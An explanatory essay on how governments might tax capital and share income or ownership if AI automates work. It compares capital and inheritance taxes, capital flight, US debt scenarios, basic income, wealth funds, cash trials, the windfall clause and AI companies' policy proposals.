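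A tax on capital would slow growth if the people who receive the revenue spend it, because growth depends on saving once machines build machines. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and owners reinvest everything. A 2% annual tax then cuts growth from 20% to 18% if the recipients spend all the revenue, and after 30 years the economy is 40% smaller than it would have been without the tax. If they invest the revenue instead, growth doesn't slow.

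A progressive consumption tax would have much the same effect on what people can buy, but Trammell and Patel worry that the rich would delay spending until a friendlier government cut the rate. The tax would also leave ownership unchanged, and they think ownership may bring political power. Korinek and Lockwood differ mainly in that their model counts only what people consume. Weinzierl is closer to Trammell and Patel. He argues that taxing capital owners helps people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit may outweigh the investment the tax discourages.

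Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. People seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and around half of what they leave is simply money they hadn't spent when they died. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing the living would. They also suggest making rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as US foundations must. If the state confiscated any shortfall, this would amount to a 100% tax on saving above some level.

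### Capital that can leave

All these taxes on capital are harder to collect if the capital can move. Suppose a country puts a 20% tax on what machines earn in the workshop with ten workers and thirty hammers. One more hammer there adds 0.125 tables a day, of which its owner now keeps 0.10. If owners can keep 0.125 abroad, they start moving their hammers. Each hammer that leaves makes the remaining ones more valuable, so after about four have left, owners keep as much at home as abroad and the outflow stops. If the machines were instead robots that need no workers and make half a table a day anywhere, their owners would keep 0.4 at home or 0.5 abroad. That gap would stay the same no matter how many robots left, so all of them would leave.

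Owners can build new factories and data centres in another country even if they can't move existing ones. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries and responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes about eight years for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the capital. At 100% a year, it takes about seven months. Rapid obsolescence speeds up the shift. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and the owner doesn't replace them, half of the capital in the high-tax country is gone in two years.

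Trammell and Patel expect that robot factories could operate almost anywhere, perhaps eventually in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax them. They conclude that an effective capital tax would need international coordination, and they expect such coordination to get harder. Today a tax haven is usually a small economy that others can easily punish, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots could become too powerful to punish. Their main hope is that AI will make it easier to monitor and enforce agreements.

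Consumption taxes are harder to avoid by moving abroad, because people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. Taxes on land are safe too. The harvesting tax is very vulnerable to relocation, since Korinek and Lockwood's model has only one government and doesn't let machines move elsewhere. Wossnig models a levy on the value that AI produces within a country, which falls between these extremes. Companies can't shift that value abroad as easily as profit, but critics object to similar levies on revenue because companies have to pay them even when they make a loss.

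### US debt and the tax base

Over the next few decades, AI might improve public finances if it raises growth before wages collapse. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from official projections in which US federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 30 years. It then adds faster productivity growth from AI and keeps policy unchanged.

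| What AI does | Extra productivity growth, per year | Debt after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond the official projection | None | 175% |
| Raises all incomes in proportion | 0.5 points | 136% |
| Raises only the incomes of the richest fifth | 0.5 points | 126% |
| The same, but many workers also lose their jobs | 0.5 points | 126% |
| Displaces more workers, and all gains go to capital owners in the richest fifth | 1 point | 126% |
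| The same growth, but the richest fifth gain from both capital and labour | 1 point | 81% |

The last two rows show the cost of taxing capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15% of the extra capital income, compared with 25.9% of the richest fifth's overall income. Much of the gap comes from the low tax on new investment, which is only about 6% on the normal return to equipment. So if all the gains go to capital, doubling the boost to growth does no more to hold down the debt.

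They also warn that the improvement may be partly illusory. Debt falls by 39 points in the first AI scenario, and 30 of those points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, the pensions of people already retired rise with prices, not wages. Congress has historically kept most other spending roughly constant relative to GDP, and it might do so again. Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, likewise doubts that politicians facing social upheaval would think much about fiscal prudence (Rogoff 2026).

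ITIF, which receives funding from industry, sees no need to redesign the tax system. It calculates that the US labour share would have to fall from 57% to 52% in one year for tax revenue to drop below its starting level, and to about 21% by the tenth year for revenue to stay there. It calls such a fall close to implausible, since the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year over the past 73 years.

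The calculation sets a very low bar for considering the tax base safe. Revenue in ITIF's example grows by about 4% in a year when the labour share is stable, which suggests that the growth rate includes inflation. With real growth of 2% a year, a labour share of 39% in the tenth year would be enough to keep revenue from growing. In ITIF's tenth-year case, revenue is unchanged in dollars but has fallen from about 17% of GDP to 11%.

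ITIF also assumes that the government collects nothing on income that shifts from workers to owners, which weakens its own case. If the government collected the 15% that Dynan and colleagues estimate, the shift would cost about 0.7% of GDP instead of 6%. The tax base could then survive a very large fall in the labour share. But this argument holds only if governments can keep taxing capital income, and ITIF opposes taxing it more, saying that this would discourage investment in AI and research and help competitors such as China.

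## Sharing the income or the ownership

However a government raises the money, it must choose whether to give people cash, services or a share of the machines. Trammell and Ho order the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. That control matters most if people can no longer influence governments through their work.

| Proposal | Who holds the capital | What citizens receive | If the government stops paying | If a firm moves abroad |
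| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Private owners | Gifts | Gifts may continue | Gifts may continue |
| Universal basic income | Private owners | Cash | Payments end | The government loses tax revenue |
| Universal basic services | Private owners | Free housing, food, care and so on | Services end | The government loses tax revenue |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Cash or services | Payments end, but the state keeps the assets | The fund still collects dividends |
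| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Dividends, and perhaps votes as shareholders | Dividends continue | Dividends continue |
| Capital with off switches | Each citizen | Income, and physical control of some machines | Owners can shut machines down | Owners can shut machines down |

Philanthropy could last if machine owners cooperated only with other owners who donated. Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on this, though some donations may come. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of whom will soon be very rich, are exploring where to donate.

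A basic income pays everyone the same amount of cash with no conditions. Basic services give everyone necessities such as food and housing directly, which the Nordic welfare states don't do. A free flat protects people from rising rents better than a fixed payment does, but it gives them less choice.

A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state, can partly protect a country's income when a company moves abroad. If the company moves its factories to Singapore, its home country may no longer be able to tax them, but a fund with shares in the company still receives dividends. But the new host country could tax those dividends heavily or seize the factories.

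With universal basic capital, a government that wanted to cut off people's income would have to seize millions of private accounts, which is harder than leaving a payment out of the budget. Its weakness is that people can sell their assets. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold theirs for very little. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling the assets, and similar limits on borrowing against a future basic income.

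Owning shares individually doesn't always give people more say than owning them through a fund. A fund with a tenth of the votes in every company can cast them together, whereas ten million small shareholders with the same number of votes between them might not bother to vote.

Off switches would let owners withhold their machines as strikers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho include them to show how far control could go, and accept that the risks to critical infrastructure would be immense. One person switching off a ten-millionth of the capital would achieve nothing, so people would still have to organise, although a hacker who gained control of all the switches could act alone.

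### What a fund pays, and what the same money pays as cash

Suppose output is $100,000 per person, and 40% of it goes to owners of capital after they replace worn-out machines. The capital is worth $500,000 per person, so it earns 8% a year. If the government invests $3,450 per person each year and reinvests the returns, after ten years it has $50,000 per person, or a tenth of the country's capital. The fund can then pay each person

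fund's share of capital × capital share of income × output per person = 0.10 × 0.40 × $100,000 = $4,000

a year. The table also shows what happens if output later doubles, with the capital share either unchanged or up to 80% because of automation.

| Yearly payment per person | First ten years | Afterwards | Output doubles, capital share 40% | Output doubles, capital share 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
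| Fund owning 10% of capital | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| The fund's contributions, paid out as cash | $3,450 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Permanent transfer of 4% of output | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Permanent transfer from a 10% tax on capital income | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |

The fund and the ten years of cash cost the government the same. Anyone who invested the cash at 8% would end up with the same $50,000, so the fund's advantage depends on people spending the cash or investing it badly.

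A permanent tax of 10% on capital income raises as much as owning a tenth of the capital, and it starts immediately, while the fund first requires ten years of saving. But legislators have to keep voting for the tax, and it works only on capital they are able to tax.

The table assumes that the fund keeps its 10% share as the economy grows. With steady growth of 3% a year, the fund would have to reinvest $1,500 of the first $4,000 to keep that share.

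Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out capital when people could buy shares with a basic income. They give three possible reasons. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Wide ownership may protect everyone, including those who would rather have the cash, from a few owners with too much power. And a large fund can invest in private firms that are closed to small savers.

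### Alaska, Norway and the cash trials

Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between about $1,000 and $2,000. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend. They found no effect on total employment but a 1.8 percentage point rise in part-time work. The dividend is too small to show what people would do if it were their whole income. Recipients also spend it in shops that employ other Alaskans, and that spending wouldn't support jobs in the same way if machines ran the shops.

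Alaska's politics may be more informative. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. The fund still had its assets, but residents had no right to the income. The cut happened in a democracy whose voters had jobs and liked the dividend.

Norway's government aims to spend about 3% of its fund's value each year through the ordinary budget rather than send people cheques, so Trammell and Ho class the fund as closer to basic services. The fund holds more than $300,000 per person, so 3% comes to at least $9,000 each a year. It invests only outside Norway, which shows that a country can live partly on capital located elsewhere. But Norway bought those assets with oil money while most of its adults worked and paid tax, and a country without a windfall would first have to take the money from somebody.

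Cash trials are far more numerous. In *Right on Time* (2026), Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, counts more than 250 US pilots in the past decade. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund one of the largest US trials. In that trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. They reported in 2024 that people who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than those who received $50, and that their employment rate was about two percentage points lower.

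In Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues studied payments of about 75 cents a day to every adult in selected villages, promised for two years in some villages and twelve in others. After about two years, people weren't working less overall, though some had moved from wage jobs to their own small businesses. This shift was stronger where people expected twelve years of payments, which suggests that payments have more effect when people believe they will last.

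These trials mostly measure whether people stop working when they get cash, which hardly matters if machines do the work better. The money also comes from outside, and the recipients' neighbours or employers still earn a living in the usual way. No trial can test whether a government would keep paying a whole population that it didn't need.

### Who should stop working first

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, argue that society should phase out work gradually, starting with the least productive workers. They imagine a planner who cares equally about everyone and can distribute output freely. The planner gives everyone the same consumption and asks people to work only if what they produce is worth more than the leisure they lose.

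Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of leisure and with the logarithm of consumption above subsistence. The fraction of available time that a person should work is then

1 − (consumption − subsistence) / (output from working all the time)

or zero if that is negative. The table applies this to three people who could produce $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000 a year if they worked every available hour. Subsistence costs $10,000.

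| Machines produce | Each person consumes | $30,000 worker | $60,000 worker | $90,000 worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $35,000 | 17% | 58% | 72% |
| $130,000 | $60,000 | 0% | 17% | 44% |
| $220,000 | $80,000 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The least productive worker stops working first because society loses the least output that way. Korinek and Juelfs contrast this with welfare systems that require people with low productivity to work for their benefits.

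No government could follow the table exactly. The $90,000 worker would consume no more than the others and have less free time, so anyone able to produce that much would have a reason to hide that ability. While human work still matters, pay has to reward it. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge these limits, but they still want governments to stop making benefits depend on work. They add that people with another income can turn down bad jobs, so employers have to offer higher wages or better conditions.

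For now, they favour benefits aimed at people in need. When they wrote, $1,000 a month for every American would have used up almost all federal revenue. Once most people need support, there is less to gain from working out who qualifies, so a basic income for everyone becomes more attractive.

Some people would want to keep working even without pay, because they like the structure or the companionship. In the model, a planner never phases out the work of someone who enjoys it enough, however little it produces. That person doesn't need a subsidy to keep working.

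A payment that depends on working makes sense if the work benefits others in ways an employer doesn't pay for, such as political stability, or if workers underestimate how much good the job does them. If a year of someone's work is worth $3,000 to neighbours and brings the worker another $2,000 of benefits that they overlook, the right subsidy is $5,000, even if a machine could do the job for nothing. Agreeing on such figures would be very hard. Korinek and Juelfs also suspect that society could eventually find better ways to provide friendship and structure than paying people to do unnecessary jobs.

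### Promises and shares before the transition

*A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes the windfall clause as a commitment by AI firms to donate a large share of extraordinary profits above a set threshold. Firms make this commitment before they know whether their profits will reach the threshold.

Suppose a company promises half of any yearly profit above $1 trillion. It would owe nothing on a profit of $900 billion and $1 trillion on a profit of $3 trillion. If the company now sees a 1% chance of the larger profit, the promise has an expected cost of $10 billion for that year. Making the same promise after earning that profit would cost $1 trillion, a hundred times as much. Companies should therefore be much more willing to sign early.

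A court would still have to be able to enforce the signed promise against what might by then be the richest company in history. The company could also keep its reported profit low by spending everything on new data centres, or lose business to rivals that never signed. $1 trillion is about $120 for each person in the world, or $2,900 for each American, so the size of the payment depends heavily on who counts as a beneficiary. In slides for the Bank of England keynote, Korinek calls the distribution of income between countries the most severe part of the problem. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* objects to relying entirely on redistribution, whether through a windfall clause or a basic income.

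Part of the case for spreading ownership early is that it would help insure people against technological change. Korinek and Juelfs point out that if people could buy such insurance, those who lost their wages would be paid by those who gained. Nobody sells it. Shares are the nearest substitute, but many US families own none, and the median family's wealth equals only about two years of income.

Shares bought early can insure workers against losing their wages to machines, though they aren't necessarily a bargain, since today's prices already include what investors expect from AI. Suppose a $5,000 stake grows to $100,000 if machines replace workers and shrinks to $2,000 if they don't. An owner whose stake grows has probably lost a wage and needs the money, while one whose stake shrinks has lost $3,000 but still has a job. Workers who wait until everyone can see that machines are replacing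 them will be too late to get this protection, because share prices will already have risen.

Acting soon also makes political sense because voters have more bargaining power while the economy still needs their work. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures called for early action on economic and social disruption, according to Guggenheim.

*A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* proposes instead that central banks keep total spending on a steady path and let prices fall as productivity rises. If output doubled while spending stayed the same, prices would halve. That would help people with wages, pensions or savings, but a person with none of these would still be unable to buy anything.

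### What the AI companies propose

AI executives no longer agree on basic income. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes Elon Musk calling for a "universal high income" paid by the US government, while Sam Altman has become less enthusiastic about basic income and would rather give people an ownership share in what AI creates. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Futurism's *Market Intelligence* objects that this would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. A fund that held shares from many industries and paid out an average of several years' returns would reduce this risk, but people who lived on it would still lose income in a long slump.

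*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, assesses whether each of eleven policies would give people agency and democratic power, protect their welfare, work in different scenarios, and be feasible. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, though the institute says its essays aren't Google's official view (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

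A research paper from the company, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 measures and recommends starting with a negative income tax. This pays people a guaranteed amount, minus a fraction of what they earn. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a fraction of one half,

payment = $12,000 − 0.5 × earnings

down to a minimum of zero. Someone who earns $60,000 gets nothing. If that person's wage falls to $10,000, the payment is $7,000, and with no wage it is the full $12,000. The paper calls its plan a "least regret" strategy, which fits this formula well, because the payments cost little while wages are high and rise without a new law if wages collapse. The paper scored the measures with an automated, multi-agent method, so its ranking is closer to structured judgement than to evidence from people's lives.

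Anthropic starts with ownership, proposing to expand the investment accounts that the US government already funds for newborn children. It wants to make these accounts permanent and extend them to young adults starting work and to workers in jobs exposed to AI, with a path to covering all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain or move. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the accounts can currently hold only index funds, and the company would also let them hold stakes in AI companies.

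Anthropic says the accounts must start before disruption is visible, because they take time to grow. At 7% a year, a $1,000 account grows to only about $1,400 in five years. The company accepts that accounts alone can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would expand unemployment insurance, with monthly payments for displaced workers whose insurance has run out and for new entrants who can't find a job. New entrants would have to show they had looked for work, and people who took jobs in fields such as child care and public safety would get more. Korinek and Juelfs would rather not attach work conditions to benefits, but the extra money for care work could fit their case for subsidies if that work helps people beyond those who pay for it. Anthropic mentions basic income, sovereign wealth funds and sharing equity only for unprecedented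 unemployment, where it says it is less certain about the right answers.

On Trammell and Ho's scale, Anthropic's first choice gives citizens more control over capital than the negative income tax does, but that control would be small unless the accounts became very large.

Both companies have a stake in which policies governments choose. A negative income tax would leave the ownership of Google unchanged, although Google's shareholders might have to help pay for it. If AI companies donated shares to the public, it would cost their existing owners something, whereas if governments bought the shares, the price would tend to rise. Either way, millions of voters would own shares and so have a reason to dislike taxes or rules that cut AI profits.

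In 2025, Anthropic said that taxes on computing and tokens deserved serious study even though they would directly reduce its revenue. It has also said it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. Alongside its 2026 framework, it committed $350 million, about a dollar for each American, to policy research and a fellowship programme.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that plans from the AI companies can't work, because people usually win such settlements from the powerful rather than receive them as gifts. The public also hasn't decided what it wants, and nobody yet knows what the economy will look like. Alaska's dividend is a partial counterexample, since politicians set it up without a revolt. And uncertainty about the economy is a reason to prefer measures that adjust automatically, such as a payment that rises as wages fall or a stake in capital that pays more as capital's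 share of income grows.
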